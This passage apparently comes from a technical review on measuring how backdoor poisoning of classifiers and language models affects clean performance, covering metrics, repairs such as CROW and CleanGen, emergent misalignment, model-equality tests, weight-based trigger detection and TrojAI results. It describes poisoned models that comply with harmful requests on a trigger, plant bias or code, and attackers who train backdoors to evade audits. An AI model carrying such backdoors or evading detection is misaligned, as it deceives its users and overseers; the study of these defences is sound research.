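| 2 points | 3,500 | 1,550 |
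| 1 point | 14,000 | 6,200 |

These numbers assume that the poison does no harm. If it truly lowers the score by one point, that is only two points short of a three-point margin, and the unpaired test needs about 3,500 questions instead of 1,550. Singh uses the formula for a stricter claim, that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. With the sample size it gives, a harmless model has only about a 60% chance of passing that stricter test, so Singh's published tables are probably too optimistic.

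*Pick your Poison* set a two-point limit for defences, which could also serve as the margin for an attack. At 87% accuracy, 100 questions would be far too few to test this margin, but the full MMLU test, with about 14,000, would be ample.

The formula also works for grades, with $s$ as the standard deviation of the difference between two models' grades on the same question. If that were 2 points on MT-Bench's scale of 1 to 10, a tester using its 80 opening questions could rule out only drops of about 0.56 points or more. The differences in clean utility between doses in *AutoBackdoor* were all below 0.25. To rule out a drop of 0.2 points, the tester would need more than 600 questions.

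### Drops in points and drops in percent

The same drop in points is a larger share of a low score than of a high one. The performance drop rate accounts for this by dividing the drop by the clean model's score, so a 3-point fall from 87% to 84% is a drop rate of 3.4%. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* recommends that an attack have a small drop rate on clean inputs and a large one on poisoned inputs.

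The two measures can rank the same results differently:

| Clean model | Poisoned model | Drop in points | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 87% | 84% | 3 | 3.4% |
| 23% | 22% | 1 | 4.3% |

The drop rate makes the first row look nearly harmless, although the poisoned model there makes twice as many errors as the clean one, which would matter a great deal in a system that reads medical prescriptions. The last row, which gives the LogiQA scores from the Pythia comparison, has the worst drop rate, but that 4.3% comes from about seven questions out of some 650. LogiQA has four options per question, and neither model did measurably better than the 25% expected from guessing, so the clean model had no measurable skill for poisoning to reduce.

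For multiple-choice tests, it helps to first subtract the score expected from guessing. If a model falls from 35% to 30% on a test with four options, the drop is 5 points and the drop rate is 14%, but the model has lost half of the 10 points it had above the 25% expected from guessing.

A relative measure also depends on which clean model is the baseline. On ARC Easy, the poisoned Llama model scored 75% and its clean-trained control scored 50%, which gives a drop rate of −50%, a large improvement. Measured against the original model, the drop rate would be 21%. Readers can calculate both rates if a paper reports all three scores, but not if it reports only a drop rate.

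### The floor under an attack score

Attack metrics also need a clean model for comparison. Dey and Islam use "clean-label floor" for the score of a classifier trained on correct labels, such as the 6.1% for dogs and cats mentioned earlier. Payload leakage and near-trigger accuracy need the same comparison.

Clean language models can already comply with many harmful requests. Fogel and colleagues also attached their backdoor to DeepSeek-llm-7b-chat, an older model with light safety training. On 88 harmful requests wrapped in a prompt meant to get round refusals, the clean model complied with 27.3%. The poisoned model complied with 23.9% without the trigger and 79.5% with it. The 23.9% leakage rate would look alarming without the clean model's rate for comparison. The backdoor accounts for roughly 52 of the 79.5 points, which is the increase over the clean model.

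Fogel and colleagues also report a stricter count, using only the 58 requests that the clean model refused with and without the trigger and the poisoned model refused without it. With the trigger, the poisoned model complied with 82.8% of these. This count leaves out requests that would have succeeded anyway, but its baseline is zero by construction, so it cannot measure how often a model complies by chance.

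The trigger can raise the floor. In a test of a second trigger, a phrase of three ordinary words, the clean Qwen model complied with 2.6% of 115 harmful requests without the phrase and 7.8% with it. The difference is only six requests and may be noise, but the tester should still measure the floor with the trigger in place, because the attack success rate includes any effect the words have on a clean model.

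Clean training can raise the floor as well. When Draganov and colleagues asked models to name their favourite leader, country or religion, their clean-trained controls almost never named the target (0.25% on average, against 51% for poisoned models). They then used the same method to make Llama-3.1-8B claim to be conscious, or to be smarter than people and other models:

| Model | Claims to be conscious | Claims to be smarter |
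|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 0% |
| Clean-trained control | 16% | 10% |
| Poisoned | 56% | 100% |

For the second claim, the baseline would be zero if taken from the original model, but training on clean data alone raised the rate to 10%. The poison therefore added 90 points, and a weaker attack that reached only 10% would have had no effect.

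## Do several metrics tell more than one?

Most papers on poisoning report a single clean score for each task. Fendley and colleagues allow several, which together should capture how a poisoned model differs from a clean one. They don't say which metrics to choose or how many, and their formula still averages one score over the task that the attacker poisoned. Extra metrics are useful only if poisoning can change them without changing the usual score. Classifiers are the hardest test of this idea because clean accuracy suits them so well.

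### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a clean network and a poisoned one each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. If both make the same 100 mistakes, they behave identically on this test. If their mistakes fall on different photographs, they disagree on 200. Both networks have 90% clean accuracy in either case.

A tester can measure the difference as agreement with the clean model:

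$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_p(x_i)=f_c(x_i)],$$

where $f_p$ is the poisoned network and $f_c$ the clean one. In the example, agreement lies between 80% and 100%. It needs no correct labels, so a tester can compute it on any unlabelled photographs. But it cannot show which network is better, and the tester has to compare it with the agreement between two separately trained clean networks. For image generators, LPIPS against the clean model's pictures does a similar job.

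Clean accuracy also dilutes damage to a single class. With ten equally common classes, a loss of ten points in one of them lowers the average by one point. An obvious class to check is the one the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, reported target-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on clean test inputs from that class. They attacked semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones that it labels itself. In most experiments they added a faint grid to images of the target class, altering 0.2% of the training data or less. These are four of their results, with the training method in brackets:

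| Data set | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Target-class accuracy, no attack | Target-class accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers (FixMatch) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| STL-10, photographs (FlexMatch) | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 85.8% | 49.8% |
| STL-10, photographs (UDA) | 88.1% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 80.4% | 57.1% |
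| CIFAR-10, photographs (FixMatch) | 91.1% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 88.1% |

On the house numbers, the target class lost 2.4 points while clean accuracy did not change. Shejwalkar and colleagues call losses of this size negligible, and for most uses they are, but clean accuracy alone would not have shown this one.

Target-class accuracy can also test an explanation for a change in average accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network became 2.4 points more accurate under attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the trigger helped networks like this one learn the target class, which raised the average. But the target class gained only 0.1 points, which adds 0.01 points to the average over a test set of ten equal classes. Nearly all of the gain must have come from the other nine classes or from chance differences between training runs.

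Target-class accuracy has two weaknesses. Each CIFAR-10 class has only a tenth of the test images, so the margin of error is about three times as wide as for clean accuracy. A network that assigns the target label too often will also score well, even though it gets more images from other classes wrong. For example, a network that labels every sign "speed limit" has a target-class accuracy of 100%. A tester should therefore also report accuracy on the class the attacker wants to disguise, such as stop signs, or on every class.

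For models that do many things, clean performance is broken down by task or subject instead of by class. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) studied vision models that carry out whatever task a pair of example images demonstrates, such as removing noise. They argue that no single metric can cover such a model. They score clean performance on the attacked task separately from the other tasks, using each task's own metric. Chen and Zhu did much the same for an image generator when they tested it on prompts for black-and-white pictures, where they found the damage.

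### Ten attacks, one clean accuracy

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers across four data sets. They looked for "footprints", measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in the input, the features and the parameters. An input footprint is the change that the trigger makes to the picture. A feature footprint is the distance between the network's internal descriptions of triggered and clean pictures. A parameter footprint means that the backdoor depends on a few identifiable channels, the groups of neurons that make up a layer.

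The table shows five of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with one metric for each kind of footprint. LPIPS here compares an image with its triggered version. The last column is the largest change the trigger causes in any channel of the final convolutional layer. Four of the attacks each poisoned 5% of the training images, while DFBA edits the weights and poisons no data.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Input (LPIPS) | Features (distance) | Parameters (channel change) |
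|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| BadNets | 94.5% | 100% | 0.0044 | 2.01 | 3.90 |
| BppAttack | 94.4% | 99.8% | 0.0002 | 1.91 | 8.50 |
| DFST | 95.0% | 100% | 0.1650 | 2.26 | 6.41 |
| Grond | 94.7% | 92.9% | 0.0029 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 94.3% | 100% | 0.0017 | 15.2 | 413 |

The clean accuracies differ by at most 0.7 points, while the changes to the picture differ by a factor of about 850 and the changes to the channels by a factor of about 170. DFBA's trigger barely alters the picture but greatly changes one channel.

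Tajalli and colleagues then checked whether metrics rank the attacks in the same order. They calculated a rank correlation using 76 combinations of attack, data set and poisoning rate. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Metrics compared | Average rank correlation within a data set |
|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 |
| Features with features | 0.61 |
| Parameters with parameters | 0.50 |
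| Features with parameters | 0.42 |
| Input with features | −0.09 |
| Input with parameters | −0.28 |

How hard a trigger is to see therefore barely predicts how hard the backdoor is to find inside the network. If anything, attacks with faint triggers left slightly larger traces in the parameters.

These footprint metrics do not measure clean performance. The input and feature metrics, and most of the parameter metrics, compare behaviour with and without the trigger, and the differences they measure would not affect a user who sends only clean inputs. But they do illustrate how to choose clean metrics. Two of the input metrics, mean squared error and peak signal-to-noise ratio, always rank attacks identically because one is calculated from the other, so reporting both adds nothing. A second clean metric is useful if it could plausibly disagree with the one already in the table.

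The study also includes an attack that left clean accuracy high because it failed. When BppAttack poisoned 0.3% of Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, clean accuracy was 88.3%, slightly above the unpoisoned network's 87.7%, but the attack success rate was 1%, so the network had hardly any backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate with any claim of stealth. The same figures should accompany any claim that an attack is harmless on clean inputs.

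Clean accuracy was still useful in these experiments. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, cut it from 73.3% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100.

### After a repair

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* scores each attack on four metrics. Effectiveness is how strongly the model shows the attacker's bias, and utility is its accuracy on MMLU. Resistance is how much of the bias remains after an attempt to remove the backdoor, and costliness is how much MMLU accuracy the model loses in that attempt. The attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the training data.

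The study tested two repairs on Llama-2-7B-chat. CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal states change smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside and replaces any token that is far more probable under the suspect model than under the clean one. The table covers attacks that make the model negative about OpenAI, with a training set of only poisoned examples. Negativity is scored from 0 to 1.

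| Attack | Negativity before repair | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before repair | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.13 | not measured | not measured | 46% | not measured | not measured |
| Training on hostile answers by GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 46% | 36% | 46% |
| Training on hostile answers derived from the model itself | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 42% | 30% | 46% |
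| Training to prefer hostile answers | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 35% | 36% | 45% |
| Composite trigger of several words | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 44% | 41% | 46% |

In the first attack, CROW removed none of the bias and lowered the MMLU score by ten points. In the second, it removed all of the bias and lowered the score by twelve. A reader who saw only the MMLU scores would think the two repairs had gone about equally badly, and one who saw only the negativity scores would think the second had succeeded.

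In the third attack, the model repaired with CROW scored ten points lower on MMLU than the unpoisoned model. Comparing it only with the poisoned model would hide this drop, because the poisoning had already lowered the score and CROW changed it by one point. The study does not report how CROW affects a model that was never poisoned, so some of the drop may come from CROW itself.

CleanGen did far better on both counts, but it needs two language models in memory at once.

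CROW sometimes overcorrected, leaving several models with a planted positive bias more negative than the original. A model trained to be positive about abortion scored 0.15 for negativity before the repair and 0.36 after it, compared with 0.13 for the unpoisoned model. A test for positive slant alone would have passed this repair.

A repair can also remove most of the payload without fully restoring useful answers. Suppose a model's payload is the sentence "I cannot help with that", and a clean-trained control gives useful answers to 150 of 200 test questions. After a repair, the poisoned model writes that exact sentence for only 10 questions when the trigger is present, so its attack success rate falls from 100% to 5%. But it declines 90 others in different words and answers 40 wrongly, which leaves 60 useful answers. The repair has restored only 40% of the useful answers that the trigger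 suppressed. The simplest way to detect this is to count useful answers to triggered questions.

With four scores, it is easy to mistake whether a higher or lower value is better on each. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, the more effective positive attacks probably did less damage to utility, although the paper concludes that effectiveness comes at the expense of utility. It reports a correlation of −0.68 between the two for these attacks, but it measures effectiveness with a negativity score, and a lower score means a more effective positive attack. MMLU stayed at 46% under the attack with the lowest negativity and fell to 41% on average under the one with the highest.

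### Narrow training, broad effects

The evidence so far concerns damage to skills, but training can also change how a model behaves while its skills stay much the same. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security holes and found that the models also became toxic on general prompts unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material caused it. The effect makes a poisoned model harder to check, because the planted examples cover one narrow subject and the change shows up in others.

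Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both sides of this. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the subject of the training data. To compare behaviours that were already common with rare ones, they expressed each rise as a share of the room left for it:

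$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A behaviour that went from 20% to 60% of answers has a shift of 0.5, as does one that went from 60% to 80%. For capability, they averaged scores on school science questions, mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. They also recorded how many answers were coherent. These are five of the eight models, averaged over the 13 data sets:

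| Model | Shift in bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Capability stayed within 1.7 points of the original for six of the eight models. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on the capability tests after training, but it behaved worse and its share of coherent answers fell by more than 25 percentage points. Someone using only standard benchmarks would have concluded that its clean performance was intact. Misbehaviour was scored only on coherent answers, so the measured change in this model's behaviour is based on a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers.

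The usual test for emergent misalignment gives a single number, the share of answers to eight open questions that a judge marks as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues compared this rate with their eight separate scores. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in those scores, so it is a fair guide to how much a model has changed overall, but it was a poor guide to what had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates, the behaviour on which the two models differed most typically differed by 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

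Other work suggests that the phenomenon is less uniform than this implies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) detected it in 7 of 23 combinations of model and random seed, and only two models showed it with both seeds. The paper scored it both by the average grade and by the share of answers below a threshold. The two metrics led to the same conclusion in all 23 cases, so the second added nothing there.

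Training on harmless data can produce misalignment rates similar to those from malicious data. *Position* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on examples of aesthetic preferences. A judge marked 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on malicious code. *Position* notes that its figure cannot separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

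Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a surface feature of their data misled them. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed enough to realign the model, and it then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the answers about the same length, the model could be misaligned again.

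The evidence is mixed on how often narrow training makes a model behave badly. There is better evidence that capability scores can miss this change when it happens, because the largest comparison found this in several models. That comparison also included matched controls trained on harmless answers for 12 of the 13 data sets, and these showed almost no shift.

### The price of a longer list

Extra metrics cost money. For each free-form prompt, Domingues and colleagues drew ten answers from the model and had two judges grade them. They trained each of their 104 combinations only once, and explain that several runs of each would have needed far more computing time. A study with a fixed budget may have to choose between more metrics and more training runs. Extra metrics cost less when they use the same answers, since one set of replies to clean prompts can supply a quality grade, a refusal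 rate and a leakage rate.

A more serious objection is that a long list of metrics makes cherry-picking easier. If the poison has no effect, each metric is about as likely to rise as to fall. With five independent metrics, the chance that at least one favours the poisoned model is 31/32, or 97%, and an author could report only that one. Choosing the metrics before running the tests and reporting all of them removes the temptation.

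Several metrics also give no single ranking. No attack in Tajalli and colleagues' comparison had the smallest footprint in all three places. Averaging the three gives a combined ranking, but it changed more than the separate ones when they left out weak attacks. Domingues and colleagues compute an average to rank models, but treat the eight separate scores as the main result. The lack of a single ranking matters little for clean performance, because a tester who wants to know whether the poison did harm can set a tolerable drop for each metric and check them one at a time.

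Checking them one at a time raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose a tester compares a harmless poisoned model with its control on 20 independent metrics, and counts a difference as real if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Metrics computed from the same answers tend to move together, which lowers the risk of at least one false positive, though seldom to 5%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so each of the 20 must be significant at the 0.25% level. By the sample-size formula given earlier for a single drop, this requires a little over twice as many questions per metric.

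Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. The model has to pass every test, so adding metrics makes an undamaged model more likely to be rejected, though it does not raise the chance of wrongly approving a damaged one. If an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. With four tests, the chance is 41%, and raising it to 80% requires about 1.7 times as many questions per test.

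### Four scores that can fail separately

These drawbacks are a reason to use only a few metrics, each chosen to catch a kind of damage that the others could miss. Four kinds have come up repeatedly: a general loss of skill, a loss limited to one class or subject, the payload appearing on clean inputs, and a change in behavior without a loss of skill.

| Score on clean inputs | For a classifier | For a chat assistant | Damage that the other scores can miss |
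|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Clean accuracy | Grades for open answers, or the share of programs that pass their tests | The model is somewhat worse at everything |
| Skill near the target | Accuracy on the target class and the disguised class | The same grades on prompts about the payload's subject | The loss affects too few test inputs to move the average |
| Payload leakage | Share of inputs from other classes that get the target label | Share of answers that contain the payload, including on lookalikes of the trigger | Fluent answers carry the payload |
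| Conduct | Agreement with the clean model | Rates of needless refusal, incoherent answers and harmful answers | Benchmark scores hold while behaviour changes |

A tester can get most of the third and fourth rows from answers already collected for the first, but the second needs extra test inputs. For an attack on a model that draws pictures or moves a robot, the skill score would come from metrics used in that field. Tajalli and colleagues' test for redundancy still applies, so two scores that always rank models alike should count as one.

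A paper should report each score alongside the same score for a clean-trained control on the same inputs. It should also report the attack success rate, since a backdoor that does not work can leave clean performance intact. If the paper tests a repair, it should report all of these results again afterwards, along with the share of triggered inputs that now get a useful answer.

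## Can good clean scores show that a model is not poisoned?

Good clean scores cannot show that a model is not poisoned, because a competent attacker makes sure the poisoned model scores well. Clean scores can show how much the poison harmed ordinary use. But someone who has downloaded a stranger's model usually wants to know whether it is poisoned at all, and a good score is almost no help with that.

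### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, of which 100 are poisoned, so a model picked at random has a 1% chance of being poisoned. A user runs a benchmark and accepts any model that reaches a pass mark. If 95% of the clean models and 90% of the poisoned ones pass, the user accepts 9,405 clean models and 90 poisoned ones. The chance that an accepted model is poisoned is 90/9,495, or 0.95%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any pass rates:

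$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{poisoned})\,P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{poisoned})\,P(\text{poisoned})+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{clean})\,P(\text{clean})}.$$

How much the test helps depends on how careless the attackers are:

| Attackers | Poisoned models that pass | Chance of poison before the test | Chance of poison after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20% | 1% | 0.21% |
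| Competent | 90% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Retrain until the model passes | 100% | 1% | 1.05% |

In the last row, a pass slightly raises the probability that a model is poisoned, because some clean models fail and no poisoned ones do. Failing is weak evidence too. With competent attackers, only 10 of the 505 models that fail are poisoned, and the rest are clean models that perform poorly.

The last row also describes how researchers build their test collections. TrojAI was a backdoor-detection research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a poisoned question-answering model had to have an F1 score above 0.75 on clean data to enter the test set for one round. In a later round, poisoned language models needed more than 38% on MMLU, so a user who applied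 the same thresholds would have accepted every poisoned model in both test sets.

Adding more clean scores changes this only slightly. If ten tests were independent and each had the competent attackers' pass rates, passing all ten would lower the chance of poison from 1% to about 0.6%. Real tests aren't independent, because a poisoned model that keeps its skills on one benchmark usually keeps them on the next. The leakage rate in the minimum set of metrics is more useful, but only against attackers who let the payload leak.

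### Triggers that no test prompt contains

A clean test can also miss a backdoor because the trigger never comes up. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts that a tester might draw contain the trigger, the chance that $m$ random prompts all lack it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives from this the number of prompts needed to meet the trigger at least once with probability $1-\eta$:

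$$m\geq\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million, a test needs about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. There is a 98.6% chance that none of MMLU's 14,000 questions contains the phrase. Even if one did, a wrong answer would lower the score by less than 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. If the attacker chose a random string of characters as the trigger, $\varepsilon$ is practically zero.

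Triggers can be far more common in use than in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers hardly ever tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Suppose 10% of real requests contain the trigger and the payload always does harm. The poisoned model then does harm on 10% of requests and a clean one never does, but both behave the same in tests that contain no trigger. The tester must therefore give both models the same estimate of harm, which will be wrong by at least five percentage points for one of them.

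Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not help if those answers give no hint of what the trigger is. But many real backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, which gives a patient tester clues about what it is.

### Comparing outputs instead of scores

A tester who has a trusted model can compare its outputs directly with those of the suspect model, without scoring them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for this, a statistical check of whether two collections come from the same source. The test is for people who use a model through a company's servers and suspect that the company has altered it, for example by compressing it to save money.

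The tester draws about ten answers per prompt from the trusted model and as many from the suspect one. For any two answers to the same prompt, similarity is the share of positions at which they have the same token. The tester averages this within the trusted model's answers ($s_{TT}$), within the suspect's ($s_{SS}$) and between the two ($s_{TS}$), and computes

$$\text{distance}=s_{TT}+s_{SS}-2\,s_{TS}.$$

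If the two models are the same, answers from different models are about as similar as answers from the same model, and the distance is near zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.20 within the first model's answers, 0.22 within the second's, and 0.17 between the two. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.08. To see whether chance could produce a distance this large, the tester shuffles all the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes the distance each time. If only 4 shuffles in 1,000 give 0.08 or more, the models almost certainly differ.

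If similarity depended only on whether each answer was right, the test could detect only a difference in accuracy, which can miss other differences between models. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that some versions of a model had similar low scores but very different outputs. One wrote incorrect code and another wrote nonsense.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

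None of this is evidence that anyone poisoned those models. The test also detected ordinary fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples. It could detect fine-tuning on programming examples from a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A buyer who compares a fine-tuned model with its original will often find a difference even if the training data contained no poison. The comparison is most useful when the seller says that nothing has changed.

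Harmless technical differences can also trigger the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the distance between two copies of the same model could be large, even with a reputable provider. On smaller models that had been compressed, the test usually succeeded only about 5% of the time, little better than the false alarm rate. Besides the hardware effects mentioned earlier, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists compiler settings and misrouted requests as causes of such differences.

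### Comparing token probabilities

Token probabilities, when the tester can get them, contain more information than the sampled words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test that requests the probabilities for a single token and looks for sudden shifts. The researchers ran it every hour on 189 live services for more than four months. When they asked providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details, and one of those said it made changes regularly. Because the test compares a service with its own past, it cannot expose a model that was already poisoned when monitoring began.

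*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which needs a reference model on the tester's own computer. The tester takes one answer from the suspect model, typically draws 100 from the reference model, and ranks the suspect model's answer among them by the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly.

CleanGen, the defence that did well against planted bias, applies a similar comparison to each token while the model is in use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, divide the suspect model's probability for the token it has just chosen by the reference model's:

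$$s_t=\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another. A token with probability 0.9 under the suspect and 0.3 under the reference has a ratio of 3 and stays. If the reference gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 and the token goes. Li and colleagues tested this on five poisoned models of 7 billion parameters:

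| Payload | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CleanGen | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| A planted line of code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| A brand name | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Harmful answers, long conversations | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Harmful answers, single questions | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

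The MT-Bench grades also illustrate the limits of clean scores. In the last row, a model that obeys its trigger 77% of the time and one that hardly ever does have grades only 0.04 apart.

The reference model can be weaker than the suspect. Li and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. But the reference must split text into the same tokens as the suspect and must not carry the same attacker's poison. CleanGen still worked when the reference had a different attacker's backdoor. A model poisoned in pretraining, like the shell agents described earlier, has no clean original to serve as the reference.

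CleanGen acts on a trigger when someone uses it, so nobody has to guess the trigger beforehand. Running the same comparison on a fixed set of test prompts loses that advantage. On prompts without the trigger, a well-made poisoned model chooses nearly the same tokens as a clean one, so neither the ratios nor a two-sample test will reveal the backdoor. Both methods work better against a poison without a trigger, such as the brand payload in the table, because any prompt could reveal it.

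Counting how many tokens CleanGen replaces is not a reliable way to detect poisoning either. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on harmless prompts, and usually a larger share on prompts with a trigger. But when the payload was a planted line of code, it replaced a larger share on harmless prompts, because that line was only a small part of a long program.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

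A backdoor may be detectable in a model's weights even when it doesn't show in the outputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to find part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The models in the paper answer questions about capital cities correctly until a trigger makes them agree with the user.

The method needs the suspect's weights, the trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A model that has learned to watch for a particular word should have changed unusually in the layers that first process it. On its own, this measurement $\sigma(k)$ for token $k$ is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes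 gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore works out how unusual each token's value is among pairs of clean models:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation over those pairs. The method returns the word-like token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

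The researcher, Snigdha Chandan Khilar, fixed the rule in writing before testing it on new triggers. The rule found a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in a version of GPT-2. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoors. It was about 0.88 for the main models and 0.79 to 0.80 for the GPT-2 models.

The method can fail if attackers know what the auditor will compute and train the model to hide it. When this was tested, the method missed both triggers it had found before, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 0.88. A different way of hiding the trace defeated the method on all 16 models. The method also wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a slower rate, though rescaling the weights fixed this. The study covers one artificial task, one payload and no model above half a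 billion parameters. It is good evidence that weights can hold information about a trigger that clean scores lack, but weak evidence that an auditor could find a trigger in a large commercial model.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues say that research converged on two ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the parameters. It is fast, but it works best when the auditor has other models for reference, and it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably more successful, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computing.

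A good detector gives much stronger evidence than a clean test. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) ran a trigger-inversion method on 140 models from one TrojAI round. It caught 81% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. At those rates, an unflagged model in the invented repository of 10,000 would have a 0.2% chance of being poisoned, down from 1%. But only 81 of the 477 flagged models, or 17%, would be poisoned.

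These rates hold only for backdoors like those in the benchmark. Yan and colleagues cut another detector's success on hate-speech classifiers from 100% to zero by changing only how intensively they trained the poisoned models. TrojAI's own evaluators saw a similar drop when they tested four detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. All four had separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in the official test, but the worst detector did about as well as guessing on these 12.

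False alarms also occur because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" Trojans. They conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, and that the huge number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for today's largest language models. The programme did little work on models above seven billion parameters or on agents, so the conclusion about the largest language models rests on less direct evidence than the others.

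### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theory sets a stricter limit on what clean scores can show. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check accuracy on applications it has kept back, but this check would not reveal that the company could sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

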